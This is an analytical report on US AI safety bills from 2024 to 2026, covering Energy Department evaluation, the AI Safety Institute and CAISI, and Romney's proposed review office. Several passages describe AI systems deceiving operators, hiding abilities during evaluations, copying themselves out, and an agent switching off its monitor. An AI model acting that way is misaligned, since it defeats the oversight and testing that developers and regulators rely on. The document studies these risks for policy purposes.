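Helena Fu, who directed the Department of Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, described the department's work evaluating AI models at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 12 September 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had been evaluating both open and proprietary models since before President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the hearing transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*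 (2025). It paired data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts. The department also had the world's two fastest supercomputers.

However, Fu's department was negotiating an agreement to bring its expertise to the AI Safety Institute, and she was not asking to take over from Commerce. If that arrangement worked, Congress could have had Energy's expertise without making Energy the regulator.

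The Energy Department had no record of regulating software companies. It also descended from an agency that Congress had split up over a conflict of interest. Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the split, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Lindsey Graham had offered as a model for AI, took over regulation, and Energy inherited much of the rest, including the weapons laboratories. Energy also both builds AI and studies its dangers, so moving the job from Commerce would not remove the conflict of interest.

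Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the energy committee's senior Republican, was more worried about spies. He cited a report that China's Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. He also complained that the department had classified a contractor's study of counterintelligence at the laboratories and refused to release it. The laboratories' security matters a great deal if developers must hand over their model weights. Fu replied that the laboratories screen foreign staff and limit what they can see. Divyansh Kaushik, a witness who wanted much tighter security, still thought Energy was ahead of other agencies in some respects.

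Josh Hawley was also on that committee. A year later he would propose compulsory AI testing at the Department of Energy, but that morning he spent his time on compensation for people exposed to nuclear waste and on American companies investing in China.

### The Energy bills of 2024

Two bills that year show what members of Congress thought Energy could do. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia independent who chaired the energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July. In *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), published by Murkowski's office, Manchin argued that using the existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save money and time. Axios wrote in *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024) that the bill would confirm Energy's place "at the center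 of the federal AI universe".

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress must still appropriate the money. Most of the bill concerned research, including new computers, scientific datasets and at least eight AI centres at the laboratories. It would also have required the energy secretary to run a programme to "evaluate and mitigate" AI risks, in consultation with Commerce and the defence and intelligence agencies.

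The programme would begin with a taxonomy of at least seven risks. Several were familiar, such as help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and malware that could threaten critical infrastructure. Two others were an AI system's ability to deceive a human operator and to act autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". This research bill therefore covered scheming and something close to loss of control, both of which a framework on extreme risks had omitted three months earlier.

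The programme would have had little power over developers. It covered only risks relevant to Energy's missions, and the bill did not require companies to submit models. The bill also reserved no money for evaluating risk, although it guaranteed each centre at least $30 million a year and set aside a tenth of the total for education and training.

Senators Manchin and Murkowski later offered a substitute that kept deception and autonomy on the list and added vulnerability to hackers and any "emerging or unforeseen risk" the secretary identified. It also dropped the $2.4 billion authorisation from the section creating the programme. The committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024, according to FYI's *Department of Energy AI Act*.

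On 18 September, Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a smaller version, the U.S. House's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), authorises $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate bill's annual figure. It orders a taxonomy of risks but doesn't name any, though its research topics include the "control" of AI systems, security and robustness.

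The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for using "existing government infrastructure" for safety work. Neither bill became law. Their progress suggests that members of both parties were comfortable with Energy studying AI risks, but gives little indication of whether they would have let the department regulate the companies.

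### A committee or a new agency

With an interagency body, Congress would not have had to choose between departments. Energy could have tested for nuclear risks while other agencies handled biology and hacking, and no scientist would have had to change employers. But when several agencies share a decision, each can blame the others for a bad one. CFIUS reduces this problem because the Treasury secretary chairs it and the president makes the final decision to block a deal. The framework did not name a chair for an AI committee. Such a committee would also need a permanent technical staff, since testing a frontier model takes more than reading a company's documents, and that staff would make it fairly similar to a new agency.

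A new agency could have been independent of both Commerce's business mission and Energy's laboratories. ControlAI, a campaign group, later proposed something similar, led by a panel of commissioners. Its proposal would have moved the AI Safety Institute out of Commerce and given it power to regulate, so Congress would not have had to start from scratch.

Building an agency is slow and expensive, and hiring might have been the hardest part. Fu and Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the energy committee that they were losing people to better-paid jobs in industry. Those who stayed were drawn by the mission and the unusual equipment. A new agency could have offered the mission but would have started without supercomputers.

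Reese called a new agency "an extreme step" because it would add another layer of approval for the military and intelligence services. Congress could have met that objection by exempting their systems. He preferred the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wasn't on the senators' list.

### Weapons decided the argument

Reese's choice makes sense if the danger is weapons, as nearly everyone in the 2024 debate over the four options assumed. Romney and King presented their framework as a way to stop bad actors from misusing AI. Their letter came closest to addressing another kind of risk when it quoted a Homeland Security warning about the "deliberate and incidental creation" of public health threats, but that warning concerns biotechnology. In June, Romney told Roll Call that he wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential" consequences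 (*Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024), but the framework still had no test for a model that disobeyed its developer.

MIRI mainly asked for evaluations of whether a model might hack other systems to gain resources, copy itself elsewhere, or manipulate its operators. Developers would have to run them during training as well as before release. MIRI admitted that this would be harder than testing for misuse. Testers would have to discover the full range of what the model can do, rather than just what a person can get out of it, and nobody had a reliable method. The framework's safeguards against theft would have incidentally helped a little, since MIRI expected them to make it harder, at least at first, for a model to copy itself out.

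MIRI did not recommend an agency for the job, but its argument weakens the case for the Department of Energy. Nuclear scientists have no special insight into why an AI agent would switch off its monitor, and any department would have had to recruit people who might have it. The Department of Energy's secure computers would still have been a good place to study a model that might try to escape. ControlAI included loss of control in its case for an independent regulator, which it wanted partly to reduce the risks of "uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI".

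Romney's group chose Commerce. In December, Senator Maggie Hassan's office announced the resulting bill in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The announcement described evaluations "similar to CFIUS", but a single under secretary would be in charge of them.

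## 2024 onward: Bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

Two days after Romney's group published its framework, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill that would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent without giving it any power over the companies whose models it tested. Members of Congress found this easier to agree on than licensing. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024. A House committee approved a similar one that September and a new version in June 2026.

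### The institute in 2024

Because the institute existed only by executive action, a commerce secretary could rename it, change its work or close it without asking Congress.

The institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign until May 2026, according to longform.social's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). No law required a company to sign, wait for test results or act on them, so the institute could warn a developer about a dangerous model but could not delay its release.

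It was also small. The House bill of 2024 would have authorised $10 million for its first year. Investors were putting that much into companies trying to build AGI about every 45 minutes, based on the figure Stuart Russell gave the Senate in 2023.

### The Senate bill

Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Support for her bill, S. 4178, was unusually balanced between the parties. Its nine sponsors were four Democrats, including majority leader Chuck Schumer, four Republicans and an independent.

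In the version that reached the full Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* would give NIST 90 days to establish the institute. The institute's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It would assess systems using public information or whatever companies chose to provide, support red-teaming, and publish tools for protecting the computers developers use to train models. It would also check whether existing tests of AI systems work, which is useful because a bad test can make a dangerous model look safe.

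NIST and the Department of Energy would jointly run a separate programme to test models that developers volunteered. Vendors of AI agents and robots could also take part. The testers would give priority to security threats, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Running it jointly was a reasonable way to settle whether Commerce or Energy should do the work, although Energy would normally charge Commerce for using its computers and experts. The programme would end after seven years, but the institute had no end date.

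The bill gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority, and no one would have to disclose information to its testing programme. If a company volunteered information it considered confidential, only the company and the institute would have access to it, though the director could share combined data that did not identify its source. Read literally, this rule would stop the institute from showing the FBI a company's confidential evidence that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

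The bill authorises no particular sum for the institute. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) lists no effect on direct spending or revenue and no mandates. The budget office did not estimate "spending subject to appropriation", the money Congress would have had to provide each year to run the institute.

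### Cruz's amendments and the missing word "safe"

The committee had planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments to the bills awaiting markup. One would have replaced Cantwell's entire text, as Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported the day before the meeting.

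Cruz mainly complained that the bill would make part of Biden's executive order permanent. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted him as saying that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". He thought the order had put NIST in charge of developing standards that other agencies would use to regulate AI. He also objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of social biases among the risks.

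On 31 July the committee approved the bill by voice vote, with a substitute text from Cantwell and Young (Senate Commerce Committee, *Executive Session*, 2024). Cruz lost several amendments aimed at the executive order but won others. One of the successful amendments targeted "AI ethics provisions", according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. It would make the president forbid any agency policy that encouraged 13 listed ideas, most of them about race and sex. One was that designers should prevent AI systems from having "disparate impacts", meaning worse results for a particular group. The amendment had no bearing on catastrophic risk, but it probably made the bill harder for some Democrats to support on the floor.

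The substitute also made less-noticed changes to the institute's job. It kept the word "Safety" in the institute's name but removed it from the list of functions. Cantwell and Young's original bill would have had the institute develop practices for the "safe" development and use of AI, which the substitute changed to "reliable and secure" development. The substitute also dropped the original's calls for measurement research into "system and model safety", guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm, and research to identify "unexpected behaviors" in models.

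The approved text never mentions loss of control or deception. It mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system and would require testers to prioritize "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", but testing a model's hacking skills would not show whether it was likely to disobey its developer. The bill comes closest to addressing that problem in its list of possible research competitions, which includes "safety and controls" and interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers) along with fentanyl detection and ship propulsion.

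### The House bill

On 9 September 2024, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the California Republican and Democrat who co-chaired the House's task force on AI, introduced H.R. 9497 with Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's chair and its senior Democrat. The U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability inside NIST. The House sponsors dropped "Safety" from the name but kept it throughout the duties, the reverse of what Cantwell and Young had done.

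The centre would measure what AI systems could do over time, research better ways to evaluate them, and help agencies manage the risks. It would also have to support research on risks "across several timescales" and assess how deploying AI could endanger the economy or national security.

H.R. 9497 as introduced does not mention loss of control, deception or autonomy either, but it defines red-teaming to include looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", a phrase that Cantwell and Young had used in their original bill and then cut. An agent switching off its monitor would count as such a behavior. A director worried about such agents could have relied on the phrase, but the director would also have been free to spend the budget on other things.

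The $10 million was for fiscal 2025 only, and the centre would close after six years unless Congress renewed it. The same committee approved the Energy Department AI bill, which authorised thirty times as much a year. As with the Senate bill, the Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2024) reported no direct spending, no change in revenue and no mandates, and did not estimate what Congress would need to appropriate.

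H.R. 9497 went further than the Senate bill in separating the centre from regulation. It would not give any agency at any level of government new regulatory authority or require companies to share data. If a company shared information with NIST for the centre's work, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use it to regulate the company's activity.

That arrangement suited the industry. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI among the bill's supporters. But it also lists the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), two advocacy groups that wanted stronger safeguards.

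The committee took up H.R. 9497 two days after its introduction and passed it along with eight other AI bills, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Members amended the bill before approving it by voice vote. Though cautious, the bill produced what DLA Piper (2024) called the "only note of dissension" at the markup.

### The attempt to pass a bill in late 2024

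By August 2024, supporters had little time left to pass the bills. The law firm Mintz wrote that month in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that the Senate bills were unlikely to pass individually, and guessed that Schumer planned to attach them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. DLA Piper suggested that the annual defence authorisation bill could be used for this.

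In October, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked congressional leaders to make the institute permanent by the end of the year. Advocates feared that a new president would close it, since the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Companies also wanted to deal with a single expert federal body, and preferred one without the power to fine them.

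The two chambers first had to agree on a text. In November, the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, compared the two bills. It noted that the Senate text did not specify which "Director" would set up the institute. The sponsors presumably meant the director of NIST, but another section of the bill used the same word for the head of the National Science Foundation. Drafters could have fixed this easily, but it would have been harder to settle whether the institute should expire, whether regulators could use its information, and whether to keep Cruz's amendment.

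Republicans won the Senate in November, which also weakened the supporters' position because Cruz would replace Cantwell as committee chair. He had already called the institute radical, and he could now wait for her bill to expire at the end of the Congress.

Cantwell formally sent S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, without the written report that usually explains a committee's intentions, according to The Lobby's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The same day, the Senate gave final approval to the defence bill, which did not make the institute permanent. Neither AI bill got a floor vote, and both expired when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

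### The institute becomes CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order less than three weeks later, but the institute survived. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in the government. It would still test models through voluntary agreements, focusing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and also look for security flaws in foreign AI systems.

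Advocates had been right that a new administration could remake the institute without asking Congress, although they had feared something worse. Even so, neither 2024 bill may have prevented the change. A statute would have fixed the institute's name and stopped Lutnick from closing it on his own. But most of CAISI's new work would have fitted within the Senate bill, which already emphasised security and voluntary standards. Congress would have had to name work on loss of control in the law to protect it.

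The centre also remained poorly funded. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, the same amount the House bill had proposed for 2025.

### June 2026: the Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte made two more proposals on the subject in June 2026. The larger was the discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) focused on the draft's plan to override state AI laws, but the draft would also have changed the centre from a testing body into something close to a regulator.

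The U.S. Congress' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have CAISI license the independent organisations that audit AI developers, but developers would not need a licence to build or release a model. The auditors would check whether a developer was following the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. The draft defines measures as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Gary Marcus suggested a similar test to the Senate in 2023, but he wanted developers to pass it before a wide release.

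CAISI would receive the audit results and could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. CAISI could also suspend or revoke the licence of any auditor that broke the rules. It would have $100 million a year for three years, ten times its 2026 funding, and could charge fees to auditors and large developers.

The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, including a model "evading control" of its developer or user.

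The plan would have to cover models that a company used internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing an oversight mechanism". That is almost exactly what the agent that switched off its monitor did. The draft also makes loss of control a "critical safety incident", although its definitions don't explain what loss of control means. Obernolte's 2024 bill had none of these provisions.

At least one clause in the draft could undermine the rest. It would stop governments from regulating an activity using information about it that a developer or evaluator gave the centre. The 2024 House bill had a similar rule, which made sense because that bill gave the centre no role in enforcement. Under this draft, the centre is supposed to pass audit findings to the attorney general, so a company facing a penalty could argue that the findings were protected. A court would then have to decide which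 clause prevailed.

The centre's authority would also expire after three years. By then, it might have only just licensed auditors and seen their first reports. Trahan's FRONTIER Act of July 2026 kept the annual independent audit, according to her office's summary, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

### June 2026: the codification bill

Obernolte's other proposal, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law for five years but omits the auditing system. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

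The text prepared for that meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers could volunteer for classified or unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The centre would also compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. Its director could report findings directly to the National Security Council, which might matter a lot if superiors in Commerce were unreceptive to an alarming finding.

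The centre would have 180 days to define which systems the programme covers. The House Science Committee's earlier draft, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), called them "covered frontier systems". The substitute drops "frontier" and refers to systems with "national or economic security implications". This would let the centre examine a small model unusually good at biology, which a compute threshold would miss.

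H.R. 9363 is almost entirely about misuse. It lists seven security threats, such as stealing a model, tampering with it or bypassing its safeguards, and all seven involve somebody with bad intentions attacking or using a model. The bill does not mention loss of control, deception or autonomy, even though Obernolte's other draft that month covered models that evade their developers. It would allow the centre to study these risks but not require it to. The director could evaluate any system he or she considered relevant, and the commerce secretary's annual report to Congress would have to cover emerging abilities that affect national security.

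The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also proposed removing the limit of 15 on technical experts hired under special rules that allow salaries up to the vice president's. He withdrew both amendments, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. The vote was therefore unanimous partly because members postponed the argument about whether the centre would have enough money to do its job.

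As of early December 2026, H.R. 9363 is not law. The name it proposes for the body is out of date, because the administration has since begun calling the body CAISSI.

### Cantwell's framework of October 2026

Cantwell, now the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, went much further than Obernolte. Her 2024 bill relied on voluntary practices, but the framework she published on 7 October 2026 calls for enforceable safety standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). NIST would write the standards with other agencies, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them.

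She also wanted those standards to address loss of human control, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents that escape secure testing environments. Systems able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face closer oversight. The title again used the word "safe", which she and Young had cut from the institute's duties two years earlier.

Requiring an audit before release would give the public more protection than the Great American AI Act draft, which relied on later enforcement. But the audit would not necessarily prevent a loss of control inside a company. Cantwell wanted continuous testing and standards for both development and deployment, so a bill based on her framework could cover internal use, depending on its wording.

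### Would a permanent institute lead to a regulator?

Cruz opposed the institute in 2024 partly because he expected its standards to become the basis for regulation. Many people who wanted regulation supported it for the same reason. If they were right, a weak institute was worth having because Congress could strengthen it later.

The best argument for this view is that an agency can't sensibly reject a model until it has people who know how to test one, and it takes years to hire them and develop good tests. A permanent institute could do that work while Congress debated what powers to grant. The Great American AI Act draft shows how this might happen, since it would have the existing centre supervise auditors. H.R. 9363 could lead to something similar by allowing the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should become a separate agency and what further authority it needs.

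Supporters of codification have also since asked for more. ARI endorsed the 2024 House bill, but by August 2026 its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) was calling for minimum federal safety standards and independent checks on whether developers met them. Cantwell made a similar shift. More capable models, new state laws and the incidents of 2026 are more likely explanations than codification, because Congress had not codified anything. The shifts suggest that backing a voluntary institute didn't prevent people from later supporting stronger measures.

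The opposite worry is that a permanent institute would let Congress claim to have dealt with the problem. Companies' support for the bills is at least consistent with this worry, because a body that can't block a release would barely constrain them. But companies may also want competent government testing for its own sake. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety" and also supports a national framework based on state safety laws. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* goes further and proposes requiring a licence for every frontier model, with audits based on standards from a neutral body such as NIST. Under that plan, NIST would supply the technical expertise and another part of government could make the decisions.

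The bills' restrictions on how regulators can use information are a more concrete reason for concern. Suppose a company volunteers a model for testing under H.R. 9363 and, for the test, hands over its own records showing that the model hides some of its abilities. No federal or state regulator could use those records to regulate the activity they describe. Officials would have to get the evidence another way, possibly without the centre's experts or its access to the model.

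This rule makes sense while testing is voluntary, because companies will probably refuse tests if the results might lead to a fine, and the government would then learn nothing. That reason no longer applies once testing is compulsory. A bill could end the protection at that point, or let the centre share evidence of an imminent catastrophe even while testing remained voluntary. H.R. 9363 does neither, so a future regulator could have no right to use much of what the centre had learned, even if the centre's testing was excellent. Congress could repeal the rule, but supporters would probably need 60 votes in the Senate if the companies objected.

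## December 2024: The Romney bill for an AI safety review office in Commerce

On 19 December 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan introduced S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The head of the office could have forbidden a developer to release a model, a power that the institute bills did not give government scientists even if they found a model to be dangerous. The office could have blocked a release only because of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks or cyber risks. It could not have required anyone to test for other dangers, including a developer losing control of its own model.

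The bill was milder than the framework published in April by Romney's group, which did not yet include Senator Maggie Hassan. The framework would have required a developer to get a licence before releasing a covered model, while the bill would have allowed the release unless the office objected. Romney, who was about to retire from the Senate, hoped the bill would be "a starting point for discussion", according to the announcement from Hassan's office.

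### Which models and data centres it covered

The Senate text covers a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and people in the United States can use it. The model must also be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or hacking. Almost any model that large would be general-purpose, so the list of specialities would rarely have mattered. It would have mattered more if the bill had set a lower threshold for specialised models, as President Biden's executive order did for biological models. A virus-design model trained with 10^24 operations could have fallen under Biden's order but not the Romney bill, even if it was more dangerous than a large chatbot.

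The condition about American users would have applied to foreign developers too. A Chinese company that wanted to let Americans download a model of that size would have had to send test results to the Commerce Department first. But the condition is awkwardly worded. A company has to evaluate a covered model before releasing it, and a lawyer could argue that a model isn't covered until people outside the company can use it. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the pre-release rules with nothing to apply to. Covering models that a company intends to offer to Americans would have avoided the problem.

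Changing the compute threshold would have required another law. The commerce secretary could only have recommended changes to Congress, at least every two years. At the rate of progress that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described, developers could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computation by the time the first recommendation arrived.

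For data centres, the bill kept the threshold in Biden's order, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A centre running at that maximum would reach the compute threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No centre sustains its maximum speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% of the maximum, the same training would take about 29 days. The H100, which many developers used in 2024, can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold. But the bill doesn't specify a precision, and at a lower one the same chips are about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would be enough. A company with 60,000 chips might reasonably have been unsure whether it had to report.

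The threshold would have missed many places where a company could train a covered model. A centre a tenth of the threshold size could train one in about 290 days at the same efficiency. Owners of centres above the threshold would have told the office their identity and the centre's location, but not what anyone was training there.

The bill dropped the April framework's duties to report heavy use of computing power and planned training runs. It instead required checks on foreign customers, including their names, locations and ultimate owners. If an American start-up rented a huge cluster, the office would have depended on the start-up itself to disclose the training run.

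### One model's path through the office

Suppose a company decides to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its obligations begin when it takes steps to start training. It has to follow the office's standards for red-teaming and other ways of reducing CBRN and cyber risks, which might include removing certain virology papers from the training data. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft, under standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It has to report on both, and the office can set up ways to verify its cybersecurity.

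When the model is ready, the company runs an evaluation that the office has designed. Hassan's office called this a "take-home test". This way the government doesn't have to run every frontier model itself, and the company's engineers probably know best how to draw out a model's abilities. But the company wants a good result, and it could get one by not trying very hard to draw those abilities out.

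The evaluation compares the model with a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model. For example, if 10 out of 100 biology graduates could plan a dangerous laboratory step correctly using textbooks, search engines and smaller AI models, and 30 could with the new model, the model would add 20 percentage points. The office would have to decide whether that increase is too large.

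Since the baseline excludes all covered models, a developer couldn't defend its model by pointing out that a rival had already released an equally dangerous one, but it could point to smaller models. If those improved until 25 of the 100 graduates could plan the step, the new model would add only five points, even though its advice was the same. This is partly reasonable, because blocking the model would then prevent less harm. But the office would find it harder to object to new models as smaller ones became more dangerous.

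The bill also doesn't specify who the person in the comparison is. A model might help a novice a great deal but a professional virologist hardly at all, so the result could depend on who is chosen.

The company then sends the results, with a written notice, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, who runs the office. The Under Secretary may decide whether to start a review. Any review must finish within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepts the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting a notice, so an overworked office could gain time by sending back notices it considered incomplete.

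During the review, officials use a standard rubric to assess the company's results and can ask for any further materials they consider necessary. They could probably ask for access to the model and repeat some of the tests. But the bill doesn't expressly provide for government testing, so the company might dispute the request.

The Under Secretary could prohibit release only after finding that the model poses insufficiently mitigated CBRN or cyber risks to national security. The office could fine the company for careless cybersecurity, for example, but could not block the model for that reason alone. If the Under Secretary prohibited release, the company would have to be told within five days after the review ended and given an explanation.

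The company can then improve the model's safeguards and ask for another review, which the Under Secretary must finish within 90 days. It can also appeal to the commerce secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. If the company used both procedures in turn and each step took as long as the bill allows, it would wait about 280 days for a final answer.

### Releasing a model while the review is pending

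The bill does not expressly require the company to wait for the review. The ban on release applies only to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. Before releasing any other covered model, the company has to run the evaluation, send a notice and submit its findings. On a literal reading, it could complete these steps one day and release the model the next.

A later prohibition might still work if the company kept the model on its own servers, because "deploy" includes providing access and a court could treat each further day of access as deployment. The prohibition would come too late if the company had already published the weights, since thousands of people might have copies by then.

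The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend this gap. They called the procedure a "pre-deployment review", and their announcement promised the Under Secretary a 90-day window. The bill would have let the commerce secretary set timelines for developers' duties, so a secretary could probably have closed the gap by requiring notice 100 days before release. But a secretary who wanted to help developers could have chosen not to. A statutory ban on release until the review was over would have been safer.

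The sponsors also promised a "presumption of approval" in their announcement, but the bill doesn't use that phrase. The bill partly had the same effect, because a developer could go ahead if the office didn't respond. A presumption can also decide doubtful cases, though. For example, a presumption of approval would require the Under Secretary to allow a model's release when the evidence that it helps people make nerve agents is weak but not negligible. The bill has no such rule, so an Under Secretary could have been stricter than the announcement suggested.

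### Penalties, staff and money

A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The office would have fined anyone who broke any other rule under the bill up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could also have asked a court to enforce the rules.

These penalties would have been oddly lenient towards a company that ignored the office altogether. The Under Secretary could start a review only after receiving a notice, and could prohibit a model only after a review. If a company never sent a notice, there would be no prohibition to break, so it would risk fines and a court order but nobody would face prison. Someone who submitted the same model, received a refusal and released it anyway could go to prison. A ban on releasing any covered model without first giving notice, with the same prison term, would have fixed this.

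The president would have appointed the Under Secretary with the Senate's consent. The job required experience in national security, but not in AI. Eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and set their pay. The 2026 bill to make the testing centre permanent would allow fewer than a third as many such hires. The Romney bill required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, but left the Under Secretary to decide whether to hire chemists, although the office's work would also have covered chemical weapons.

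The bill authorised $50 million without saying for how many years. If Congress had provided that much annually, the office would have had five times what Congress gave the testing centre for fiscal 2026. That would have been a reasonable budget for reviewing a few models a year, particularly since the developers would have run the tests, but it might have been too little if the number of covered models had grown quickly.

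### The limit to five risks

The bill restricted the office's work to CBRN and cyber risks. The office could set red-teaming standards only for those risks, and the Under Secretary could not require developers to use the evaluation to test for anything else. The definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only in connection with those risks.

The bill would also have required the Under Secretary to report to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI, which could have brought other dangers into the office's work. The first report would have been due within three years of the bill becoming law, with others at least every two years after that. The reports could have covered loss of control, although people had already foreseen that risk by December 2024. Sam Altman had proposed testing models for the ability to copy themselves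 19 months earlier. If the bill had passed at the end of 2024, the first report would have been due by the end of 2027, and Congress would have had to pass another law before the office could act on it.

A supporter could have argued that the bill also addressed misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, but only indirectly. An AI system that breaks into other computers without instructions creates a cyber risk, so the office could have tested for the skills involved. Strong protection for model weights might also have made it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. The best argument is that scheming could undermine the office's tests. If a model hides its knowledge of nerve agents during a chemical evaluation, the test is useless, so an Under Secretary could reasonably have required developers to check for this as part of the evaluation.

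But none of this would have allowed the office to reject a model because it disobeyed its developer. An agent can disobey without any hacking skill, for example by switching off its monitor using permissions it already has. The senators did not claim that the bill covered disobedience. Their statements in the announcement dealt with terrorists, criminals and foreign adversaries, and King said the aim was to prevent misuse by "bad actors looking to cause harm".

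There were good reasons for the narrow scope. An expert can usually judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and researchers can compare how people perform with and without the model. In 2024 there was no comparably reliable test of whether a model would obey its developer, as even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admitted while asking for such tests. An official who relied on a bad test might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and make the public more confident in it.

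A short list would also have protected developers from officials who wanted to use the review for other aims. An Under Secretary who disliked a chatbot's answers about elections or race could not have demanded bias tests and delayed the release until the answers improved. This protection probably mattered politically because it removed one of Ted Cruz's main complaints about the institute bill, although the Romney bill would have given the government far more power than the institute bill.

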